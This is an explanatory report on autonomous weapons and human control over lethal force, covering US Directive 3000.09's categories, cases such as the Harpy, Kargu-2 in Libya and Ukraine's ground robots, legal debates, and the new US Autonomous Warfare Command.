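# Autonomous weapons, human control and the make-up of future armed forces

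## Background: who fights and who decides to kill

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Governments have not agreed on an international definition. US policy allows the armed forces to develop and use such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, although some news reports have claimed otherwise. One attraction is that the weapons could keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator. Opponents fear that people will lose control over the use of force. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

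Autonomous weapons overlap with uncrewed systems, which are vehicles, vessels and aircraft with nobody aboard, whether a person steers them remotely or software does. The two raise different questions, though public argument often conflates them. Uncrewed systems mainly affect force structure, meaning the number and kinds of people, units and equipment in an armed force, and the question is whether machines equip soldiers or replace them. With autonomous weapons, the question is who selects a target and who approves the attack. Christof Heyns, as UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made this distinction in a 2013 report, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case. Heyns wrote that armed drones already let the people who control lethal force stay away from the place where it is used, and that autonomous robots would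 also detach them from the decision to kill.

### Four combinations

In an ordinary infantry squad, soldiers are present at the fighting and choose what to shoot at. New equipment need not change either fact. The Kargu, a Turkish attack drone with four rotors, weighs 7.7 kilograms and flies up to 10 kilometres from its operator. One soldier can handle it, according to *KARGU*, the product page of its manufacturer, STM. A squad that carries one can hit targets over the next hill, but its soldiers are still present at the fighting, and if the soldier operating the drone picks the target, a person still decides what to attack.

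A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard. Its operator sits at a screen, perhaps in another country, and a person there still chooses the target. Using drones does not necessarily reduce the number of personnel a force needs, because people have to fly them, maintain them and study their video.

A crewed warship with an automatic defensive gun is the reverse case. The sailors are in danger, but an incoming missile may leave them too little time to aim by hand, so the gun's sensors and software pick out the threat and fire while a sailor watches. Directive 3000.09 explicitly covers autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks.

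A loitering munition is an uncrewed flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Some types find targets themselves, so no person picks the specific target.

The number of robots in an armed force is poor evidence of whether people or software decide when to fire. A government could replace much of its infantry with remotely steered machines and still leave every decision to fire with a person, or keep all its sailors and hand many such decisions to software.

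### The steps of an attack

Armed forces break an attack into a sequence of steps called the "kill chain". The number of steps varies between versions, but this section uses six: find, identify, track, decide, strike and assess. The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) describes a 2023 demonstration by the American company Anduril that went through most of these steps. One soldier controlled two Altius drones, one with sensors and the other with a warhead. The drones searched for signals and found an anti-aircraft missile site. After the site was positively identified, the soldier labelled it hostile and authorised a strike. The armed drone attacked, and the software sent the sensor drone back to inspect the damage without a new order.

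Here the soldier was "in the loop", which means a person must approve each attack. A person "on the loop" watches and can stop an attack. When people are "out of the loop", nobody acts after the system is activated. The table shows what the person does at each step. Real systems vary, particularly in how much searching and tracking they leave to software.

| Step | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | Person out of the loop |
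|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Directs the search or sets its area | Sets the area and switches the weapon on | Sets the area, duration and type of target before activation |
| Identify | Confirms what the object is | Can check the software's classification | Does nothing; software compares sensor data with a stored description |
| Track | Follows the target or lets software follow it | Watches | Does nothing |
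| Decide | Approves this particular attack | Can forbid it | Does nothing; activation was the last decision |
| Strike | Gives the command; software may steer the final dive | Can break off the attack while time remains | Does nothing |
| Assess | Checks the result and decides whether to attack again | Checks the result and can switch the weapon off | May learn the result later from other sources |

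The practical difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop is what happens when that person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a lost radio link. The attack then goes ahead only if the person is on the loop. Supervision therefore depends on time. An operator with two seconds to understand a screen and press a button has the same formal power as one with ten minutes, but is much less able to use it.

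An operator in the loop also doesn't have to do everything by hand. Anduril told The War Zone that the software of another of its munitions, the Bolt-M, should leave the operator four simple decisions: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. The flying and tracking are largely automated.

People also play a part in out-of-the-loop attacks, but earlier and in more general terms. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints, the Red Cross said such weapons work from a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The weapon attacks when something in its surroundings fits the profile. The user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

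### The three US categories

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how advanced the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon system, which corresponds to a human in the loop, engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, which corresponds to a human on the loop, can select and engage targets itself, but is designed so that a person can stop the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An autonomous weapon system without such supervision corresponds to a human out of the loop. The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so the three categories are not fully separate. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but purely semi-autonomous ones do not.

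The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may search for possible targets, point them out, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon through the last part of its flight to a target already chosen (terminal guidance). "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, even those that lock on only after launch, provided that the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only what the operator selected.

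Much then depends on what counts as selecting a target. A specific target group is a discrete set of things, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, so an operator who sends a weapon against that formation has selected the target. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so if the operator sends the weapon to destroy any tank of that model, the weapon selects the target.

There is a gap between those two orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive's wording does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation. People in the brigade did choose the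 target, but their choice is now out of date, and the drones would have to determine which tanks it still covers.

### Harpy, an old autonomous weapon

None of this requires recent artificial intelligence. The Israeli company IAI developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars, and according to Just Security, it has been able to detect and attack them on its own since the early 1990s. A crew launches it from the ground towards an area where it can circle for up to nine hours. It listens for the radio emissions typical of such radars and dives at any source it detects. Radar crews often switch off their sets to avoid attack, so the Harpy can stay overhead until they switch them on again.

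The crew picks an area and a class of target but no particular radar, which makes the Harpy autonomous under the directive's definitions. Just Security also calls it autonomous, but only "arguably". That qualification is fair, because if a crew knew of one radar in the area and launched the Harpy at it, the provision for missiles that lock on after launch might make the same flight semi-autonomous.

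Targeting radar signals is also fairly safe for civilians. In a Verge article among Rešlová's documents, the drone analyst Zak Kallenborn notes that a child walking down the street will not be carrying a powerful radar, whereas software that works from camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. Newer weapons rely on such software. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to recognise, select and attack targets without an operator.

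### Altius and Kargu-2: same hardware, different orders

Anduril has described its armed Altius drones, the 600M and the larger 700M, in ways that fit different categories. In a launch statement quoted in Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*, the company called the Altius "autonomous" and said it could coordinate strikes and recognize targets. Anduril has also marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, its chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision once an Altius has identified a possible target. The company similarly told The War Zone that a person orders the strike and onboard software then carries out the last phase.

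These statements can all be true. The first describes what the drone can do, and the last describes how its users operate it. An Altius is semi-autonomous under an order that reserves each strike decision for the operator. The same drone would be operator-supervised if the operator let it attack on its own and kept only a veto. The directive allows for this because it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what the weapon "is intended to" engage, so examining the hardware would not show which category the drone belongs to.

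The Kargu-2 shows how much trouble this causes in wartime. In March 2020 forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, pushed the troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 then hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to the operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Headlines followed about the first robots to kill people autonomously.

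The panel itself did not establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked without a link to its operator, or that such an attack had killed anyone. Its account of the campaign drew partly on confidential sources. Rockets and howitzers were firing in the same battle, so it is hard to tell which weapon caused which casualties. Kallenborn thought that the report "heavily implies" the use of machine-learning software in the attack. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, accepted that the drone could work autonomously but doubted that outsiders knew whether it had.

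STM denied it. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button for the drone to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike (The EurAsian Times, 2021). By his account, the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. Turkey's procurement chief, Demir, also rejected the UN report, but conceded in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". The denial therefore concerns how the drone is commanded and used, and does not dispute the panel's account of what it can do.

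STM's later publicity has not clarified whether a person decides on each strike. The company states on its product page that the operator fully performs the strike. STM (2025) filmed a demonstration in which six Kargus detected a mock vehicle and a group of mock personnel, and the swarm split automatically, with three drones diving at each target. The company wrote that each drone can make its own decisions without a central command unit, but did not mention whether a person approved the dives.

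What happened in Libya remains unknown, and better access to the wreckage might not have helped. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that an autonomous drone looks like any other from the ground, and that even its inner workings may not reveal what it can do. The people in the convoy would have seen the same dive in each of three cases. If a soldier picked a truck on the screen and the Kargu-2 steered itself into it, the weapon was semi-autonomous. If the soldier let it choose among the trucks but watched and could abort, it was operator-supervised. If the soldier sent it down the road with no link and an instruction to attack vehicles, it was autonomous, with the soldier out of the loop.

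### Three duties under the law of war

Whatever the category, the law of war binds the people who use the weapon. Three of its duties recur in arguments about autonomy.

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack when they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
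- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to check that a target is military and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

The law professor Hitoshi Nasu applied these duties to the Kargu-2 in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Distinction is the hardest duty for a drone that attacks people to meet. Software might learn to recognise uniforms, but in a civil war fighters may wear ordinary clothes, and a farmer with a rifle may only be guarding a field. Nasu's remedy is for commanders to release the drone only where they expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to make sure of it, which removes most of the difficulty with both distinction and proportionality. On this view the law does not require human judgment at the moment of the strike, because the commander has exercised it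 beforehand and remains accountable.

The Red Cross doubts that judgment in advance is enough, because users of autonomous weapons struggle to foresee and limit the effects. It wants a ban on those that target people. Along with many governments and campaigners, it also seeks a rule requiring "meaningful human control", which diplomats have debated in Geneva. Nasu concedes that even on a battlefield without civilians, an autonomous weapon may fail to recognise fighters who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, whom the law also protects. A camera may detect that a man has dropped his rifle but miss an internal injury, and some wounded fighters cannot let go of their weapons. This problem would have arisen at once for a Kargu-2 sent after retreating men, though it hardly arises for a Harpy, which targets radars.

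## Ukraine: drones and ground robots in place of infantry

Ukraine is short of infantry and has filled part of the gap with machines. Aerial drones watch and attack, while ground robots carry supplies, fetch the wounded, lay mines and sometimes fire machine guns. People operate most of these machines, so the change so far has been much more in who is present at the fighting than in who decides to fire. But jamming keeps cutting the link between pilot and drone, and one response is to let the drone do more on its own.

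### The shortage and the kill zone

Frontline units in early 2026 often had only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some had 30%, according to *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026), a Defense News report that draws on Ukrainian commanders. In some sectors, no more than 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front, or one every 400 to 800 metres. Mykhailo Fedorov, the new defence minister, told CNN in January that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000.

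The shortage continued into the autumn. In October the Associated Press again found some units at half strength (Kullab, 2026, *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters*). A deputy commander in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, near Pokrovsk, said it barely had the people and equipment to hold its sector and would suffer greater losses if it advanced. Kullab adds that Ukraine has too few troops to make full use of the advantages its drones have won. This counts against any simple claim that drones have replaced soldiers, because drones can stop an attack but soldiers still have to occupy the ground the drones clear.

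The commander of the 53rd Mechanised Brigade said that it had up to 380 cases of absence without leave a month when he took over in spring 2026, and that recruitment and retention have improved since, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026). If he is right, the shortage of soldiers depends partly on how officers run their units, and machines aren't the only remedy.

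The other reason for using machines is the danger of crossing the area near the front, which comes mainly from first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using the picture from an onboard camera. Russian FPV drones now cover a "kill zone" along the front, where ordinary vehicles can no longer bring up supplies, rotate troops or collect casualties as they did earlier in the war (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Soldiers in forward positions still need food, ammunition and evacuation if wounded, and every trip to reach them exposes someone else to the drones.

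Ukraine fills the same strip with its own drones. OSW (2025), a commentary from Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies, estimated that Ukraine made about 2.2 million aerial drones of all types in 2024 and expected it to make more than 4.5 million in 2025, including over 2 million FPVs. Even so, it estimated that a brigade needed around 2,500 FPVs a month and used several hundred.

Fedorov turned this into an explicit strategy of attrition. In February 2026 he said that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for each square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region, and set a goal of more than 200, at which point he thought Russia could not advance further. These figures deserve some caution because they are a Ukrainian minister's account of enemy losses. Ukraine wants to trade drones for Russian soldiers because it can replace drones more easily than people.

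### What ground robots have taken over

Almost every Ukrainian brigade has gained a ground-robot company or battalion over the past two years. The Ministry of Defence counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026, 14,059 in May, 25,136 in August and 31,769 in November, or more than a thousand a day in November. The total for January to November was 203,019, according to *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

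Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and specialists from Brave1, a defence innovation cluster, verify the entries. The units earn points that they can spend on equipment, which encourages them to report every run and perhaps to make two runs where one would do. Because the system logs successes, the totals don't show how many robots set out but never arrived.

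Ukraine's counts of Russian ground robots differ widely. In November 2026 Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 that year. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was 3,213. A hit does not always destroy a robot, which may explain some of the difference. Ukraine also said the losses were forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs, which would mean the robots had been doing work that soldiers would otherwise do.

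**Supply** makes up the vast majority of ground robots' missions. *Machines instead of people* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that a robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms and that the ministry had contracted for over 22,000 robots by the middle of the year, nearly double the total for all of 2025. In one brigade, ground robots handle 70% of frontline logistics, its colonel said in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. The article also describes a unit that sent a single Termit robot on 18 sorties in a month, for a total of 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a sortie. If an operator steers all the way, each sortie spares a soldier the crossing but still takes up a large part of the operator's day.

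**Evacuation** under fire is the most complex task ground robots perform, according to a sergeant who specialises in them. A robot can carry a wounded soldier through the kill zone but cannot treat the wound, and someone has to lift a soldier who is unable to climb aboard.

Farrell also lists mining, demining, reconnaissance, launching drones and direct strikes as robot missions. The ministry's monthly totals do not include separate figures for these.

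**Holding a position** is the task closest to the infantry's traditional job. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) describes robots that carry a stabilised machine gun with day and thermal cameras, which an operator controls from a tablet, sometimes in a dugout hundreds of metres away. Ukrainian units began to field these turrets in 2024, and one armed robot reportedly held a position for about 45 days. The gun can cover a trench and stop people from crossing open ground while it has ammunition, battery power and a working link, but it needs someone to reload it and cannot search a cellar or take a prisoner.

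It is uncertain how many soldiers drones and ground robots can replace. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, estimated that units making active use of ground robots could cut their need for frontline infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026, and eventually by up to 80%. These estimates would be hard to test in an army at half strength, where it is difficult to tell whether a unit has fewer infantry because robots have replaced them or because it never had enough soldiers.

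### The Lyptsi assault, step by step

In December 2024 the 13th Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending infantry in the first wave. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) cites a brigade spokesperson. Two longer accounts that followed, The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, rely on interviews with brigade members, so all three accounts come from the brigade itself.

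The brigade commander asked whether the units could organise an all-drone assault within a week. Five to seven people began planning it. They plotted exact routes from detailed aerial images, because a crater or trench can trap a ground robot. One rainstorm can change the ground, so they updated the maps almost daily. They also set checkpoints and assigned communication channels. The team then grew and rehearsed the assault three times. An officer with the call sign "Mathematician", who advised on tactics, did not expect it to succeed.

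Soldiers moved the drones to their starting points 48 hours before the attack. This was risky because the ground robots carried so much explosive that an early Russian strike could have destroyed the whole force.

The attack began around sunrise. Reconnaissance drones gave pilots in different places a shared video feed. Ground and aerial drones then went in together. Large copters dropped munitions, FPV drones attacked (one carried an assault rifle), and a ground robot fired its machine gun. Another ground robot drove up to the Russian defences and exploded. The blast also felled enough trees to expose the position to the drones overhead.

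The Russians answered with mortars, small arms and FPV drones of their own. According to the brigade, they did not destroy a single machine, and their jamming did not bring any down. Mud caused more trouble, trapping one ground robot and bogging down a gun turret on the way back.

The assault lasted one or two hours. Robots destroyed the defences without infantry, but infantry then moved in and secured the position, which Ukrainian troops still held in February 2025.

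The brigade launched about 30 drones and used fewer than 100 soldiers, or up to three per drone, according to Mathematician, counting pilots, logisticians, planners and support staff. The drones had no swarm software, so each needed its own pilot. Technicians supported the pilots by soldering damaged components, writing firmware for the radios and rebuilding frames. Mathematician did not list the infantry who came afterwards.

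The benefit for the brigade was that these people were not under direct fire. "Robots do it, not people," said the commander of its ground-robot platoon. But the assault is not evidence that robots need fewer personnel than infantry. To reduce personnel as well as casualties, an army has to let one person run several machines, which requires more autonomy.

### From radio link to a weapon that chooses

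Jamming adds to the same pressure. An FPV pilot relies on two radio signals, one that carries commands to the drone and one that sends back the picture. A jammer drowns them out by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link can also fail without a jammer, often in the last seconds, when the diving drone drops behind trees or a rise in the ground. Ground robots have similar problems. Khartiia's robotics sergeant said electronic warfare affects them much as it does FPV drones, and that the longer answer was classified.

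One solution to jamming is the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a very thin glass cable as it flies and uses it instead of radio to carry the commands and the picture. Jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot sees the target until impact. However, the drone must carry the spool, it can fly only as far as the cable reaches, and the cable may snag or break. The drone needs no autonomy to withstand jamming, so the pilot stays in the loop and can still break off the attack at the last moment.

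Terminal guidance makes a drone less dependent on its radio link. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone into the target. If the link then drops, the attack continues. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked roughly like this, with operators doing most of the flying and giving up control only for the final dive. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person has still chosen the target. But the pilot may lose the chance to call off the strike, for example if an ambulance pulls up beside the target after the link has dropped.

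The benefit of terminal guidance is usually expressed as a hit rate, the share of drones that strike their targets, which can be very misleading unless one knows which drones were counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with the software. Fifty crash or lose their link on the way, 40 lock on to a target, and 30 hit. The hit rate is 75% counted from lock-on, which describes the software's performance, and 30% counted from launch, which matters more to a brigade that has several hundred drones for a month in which it could use 2,500. A fair test would also send guided and unguided drones against similar targets under similar jamming. A hit is not necessarily a success, since the count includes drones that strike a decoy or a civilian car that the pilot marked as a military target.

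The final step is a weapon that finds and chooses a target itself. It needs no link after launch, so jamming the operator's signal does not stop it.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact without a command. Just Security cites the operation as an example of semi-autonomous weapons use because people had chosen what to attack.

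It's a close call, however, because software that sets priorities among targets makes some of the choice. How much depends on what the operator marked. If that was one aircraft, the drone only had to reach it, but if it was a row, the drone may have selected which one to hit. This is fairly harmless with parked aircraft, because the group the drone reaches is still the one the operator saw, whereas moving vehicles might scatter before it arrived.

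Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, is autonomous if the reports about it are right. Its sensors and software let it operate even where radio control is impossible. The description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, a source on one side of the war, and mainly concerns what the V2U can do. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, that does not establish how a crew used the weapon on a given day. Just Security's test is whether a system is both "able and authorized" to select targets, and analysts can judge ability from captured hardware more easily than authorization.

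Jamming is one cause of autonomy but does not make it inevitable, because a brigade that loses its radio link can switch to cable. The choice between cable and autonomy depends on range, terrain, cost and how many pilots the brigade has. The shortage of pilots may be the most lasting pressure towards autonomy, because cable control still requires a pilot.

### Fedorov's army of robots

Fedorov left the defence ministry in July 2026. On 26 September he told a technology conference in Lviv that Ukraine needed a "new Manhattan Project", and showed an AI-generated film of humanoid and crab-like robots at the front. His first goal is to have roughly humanoid robots at the front within six months. Within a year he wants Ukrainian forces to mount an assault without infantry (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*). Eventually he aims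 to replace Ukraine's infantry with robots. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* puts the six-month goal more bluntly, as having a humanoid robot kill a Russian soldier.

Khartiia had already carried out an assault with no infantry in the first wave almost two years earlier. Fedorov's goal would go beyond that only if the robots could hold the ground they take, or at least do some of the jobs that infantry had to do at the end of the Lyptsi attack. Legs and hands might help, because the robots now at the front can drive, carry, shoot and explode, but are poor at climbing into a trench or handling objects made for human fingers.

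The first plans were much more modest than the film. Есина (2026) relayed Fedorov's interview with Forbes Ukraine in *На Украине собрались строить роботов для замены пехоты*, a short item in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Fedorov said a first prototype could be ready in a month, and his team was looking at a company with a suitable prototype. The robot's early tasks might be to launch drones, reload a machine gun or change the batteries in remote sensors. He expected a robot to cost $40,000 to $70,000 at first, and $10,000 to $20,000 in mass production.

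That month ended at the start of November. The other two deadlines fall in late March and late September 2027, so it is too early to call the project a failure or a success. The use of robots for transport has demonstrably grown since the speech, with record totals in October and November. These robots still run into difficulties, and a news photograph from 12 November shows soldiers helping one that had driven onto sand beside a road in the Donetsk region.

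The project also leaves open who would decide to shoot. A humanoid robot needs a lot of software to keep its balance and place its feet, but a distant soldier could still approve every shot. Designers will be tempted to leave that decision to the software too if the robot has to keep fighting when its signal is jammed, or if one person has to command ten robots.

### Does close combat need human judgment?

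Ray Ramos thinks handing it over would be a mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and one by a ricochet.

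Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. In close combat on the ground, however, a figure in a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to fire, and a child crouching by the road may be playing, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from behaviour and context, while computers compare pixels with learned patterns, a limit that Ramos thinks more data and computing power will not remove. He would let AI inform the decision to kill, but would always leave the decision itself to a human.

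A remotely steered robot satisfies both Fedorov, who wants to take infantry out of the assault, and Ramos, who wants a person to make the decision. Nearly everything Ukraine's ground robots have done so far has been under remote control. Their record therefore can't show whether Ramos is right, because it includes no comparison with robots that chose their own targets.

His premise about clutter is sound, but targets on land are not always harder to identify than targets in the air. The Harpy attacks radars on the ground, whose signals are easy to distinguish from anything else there. The aircraft on the airfields in Operation Spiderweb were large, distinctive and stationary. In the sky, a sensor may detect an aircraft clearly without revealing whose it is. It would be better to ask how distinctive a target is, and who or what else might be mistaken for it, than whether the fighting is on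 land.

By that standard, close combat is as hard as Ramos believes. Even a stretch of the Ukrainian front without civilians may contain wounded men, men trying to surrender and a few of Ukraine's own infantry, all roughly the size and temperature of an enemy soldier. Fedorov's list of first jobs for a humanoid robot fits this view, because reloading a gun and changing a battery do not require the robot to tell one person from another.

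Ramos's distinction between computing and judging is a weaker argument. A machine that lacks understanding might still make fewer mistakes, and the people in danger have more reason to care about mistakes than about understanding. In the Harvard National Security Journal, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023) makes the related argument that critics of autonomous weapons rely on an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. A reply in the same journal, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), denies that the critics need such a soldier. It argues that the law of war was written with human capacities and limitations in mind, so flawed humans may fit it better than machines do. It adds that autonomous weapons change the role of human decision-makers, whether or not the machines can be said to decide anything.

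That reply is a better defence of Ramos than his own story. All his sources agreed, but they were all wrong or misleading. A machine working from the same intercepts and sightings might well have fired too. But it would not have been tired after 20 hours, and Ramos says that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story shows that trained people with good equipment can make a terrible mistake in close combat. To show that a machine should not decide, he would need evidence that it would do worse, which one case of human error cannot provide.

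The story does illustrate responsibility, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. Software cannot answer for a decision in that way, although the officer who releases an autonomous weapon can answer for releasing it.

The claim that AI "structurally cannot" do the job goes furthest beyond the evidence. Ramos is arguing against people such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who treat the present gaps as temporary. Ramos's description of war, in which the enemy tries to deceive, gives a good practical reason to doubt that view. Fighters who learn what the software looks for can change how they dress and move, and last month's training data may then mislead it. But deception works on soldiers as well. Armed forces could measure how badly it affects soldiers and software, and the answer may change as the software improves.

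Ramos places human judgment at the moment of firing. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College Press, urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon, and to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement. Nasu's advice to release the Kargu-2 only where commanders expect no civilians relies on judgment before the weapon is activated. Such judgment can work if the facts behind it stay true until the weapon has finished. In Khowst, three platoons had landed on the same ridgeline, and a judgment about who was where could quickly have become outdated. The planners at Lyptsi had an easier problem, because their infantry stayed out of the position until the robots had finished.

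## The United States: a new command for autonomous warfare

The United States started its first big drone program to counter China's military build-up in the Indo-Pacific, whereas Ukraine needs drones to help half-strength brigades hold a long front. The Pentagon's main argument is that industry can build uncrewed systems cheaply and in large numbers. It also argues that nobody aboard dies when an enemy destroys one. Since 2023 it has tried to act on these arguments, first through a purchasing program called Replicator and now through a proposed four-star command.

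### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. She wanted the armed forces to have thousands of air and sea drones within 18 to 24 months. The drones were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them.

When the deadline passed in August 2025, the forces had received hundreds of drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* (2025). The Pentagon keeps the exact number classified (The Washington Times, 2025). T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, still called it "sort of, mission accomplished", because thousands more were under contract and coming off the assembly line (Aviation Today, 2025). That is generous, since the goal was to field the drones by the deadline. Pete Hegseth, the defense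 secretary, had testified in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides towards" fielding multiple thousands. Responsible Statecraft contrasts his testimony with the count of hundreds, though both can be true because he claimed only progress towards thousands.

Supporters argue more convincingly that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys new weapons, but outsiders can hardly check this claim. Some members of Congress complained that they struggled to get information about the program, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the secrecy could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analysed the costs and capabilities.

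The Trump administration folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG. The group received $226 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the administration asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

The organisation changed almost as fast as the budget. In April 2026 Hegseth planned a "sub-unified" command, a smaller headquarters similar to the one that runs the military's most secret special operations. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting the Pentagon create a full combatant command under a four-star general. In July the Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put a single manager over ground robots, swarming software, counter-drone systems and much else. On 30 September Hegseth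 announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia.

### Powers and deadlines

A US combatant command normally directs forces in one region or for one function, while the services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and so on) recruit, train and equip them. The new command would do some of both. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". These would include powers over manpower, budget and acquisition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Intercept. The command is meant to bring buyers and users of drones into one organization, so that soldiers can report faults and engineers can fix them in quick cycles. Hegseth drew this idea from Ukraine, which he said showed the need for a system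 that adapts rather than any one type of drone.

A project team named after the Battle of Agincourt is preparing the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that led Replicator. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has developed uncrewed boats and aircraft, is chief operating officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo that the two men issued on 30 November and DefenseScoop obtained. The memo gives the approved mission as integrating the forces and industry so that they can rapidly build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems "while winning the cost exchange".

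The Pentagon regulates who approves an attack separately, and that mission does not cover it. Despite its name, the command deals with uncrewed systems at least as much as with autonomous ones.

The memo set these dates:

- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** confer with Congress on the acquisition and service-like powers.
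- **7 January 2027:** send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.
- **1 October 2027:** reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin work.

A new unified combatant command needs an act of Congress. The Senate committee's bill would allow one but not require it, and would give it a narrower role than Hegseth has described. Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) quotes committee staff as saying the command would have special powers to test weapons but only "limited acquisition authorities". The staff also expected the command to eventually hand over the job of raising uncrewed forces to the services. The bill's passage was uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

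West and Strasiser write in their memo that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could delegate powers he already holds to the project, but not powers that only a statute can grant. A later secretary could revoke the delegation.

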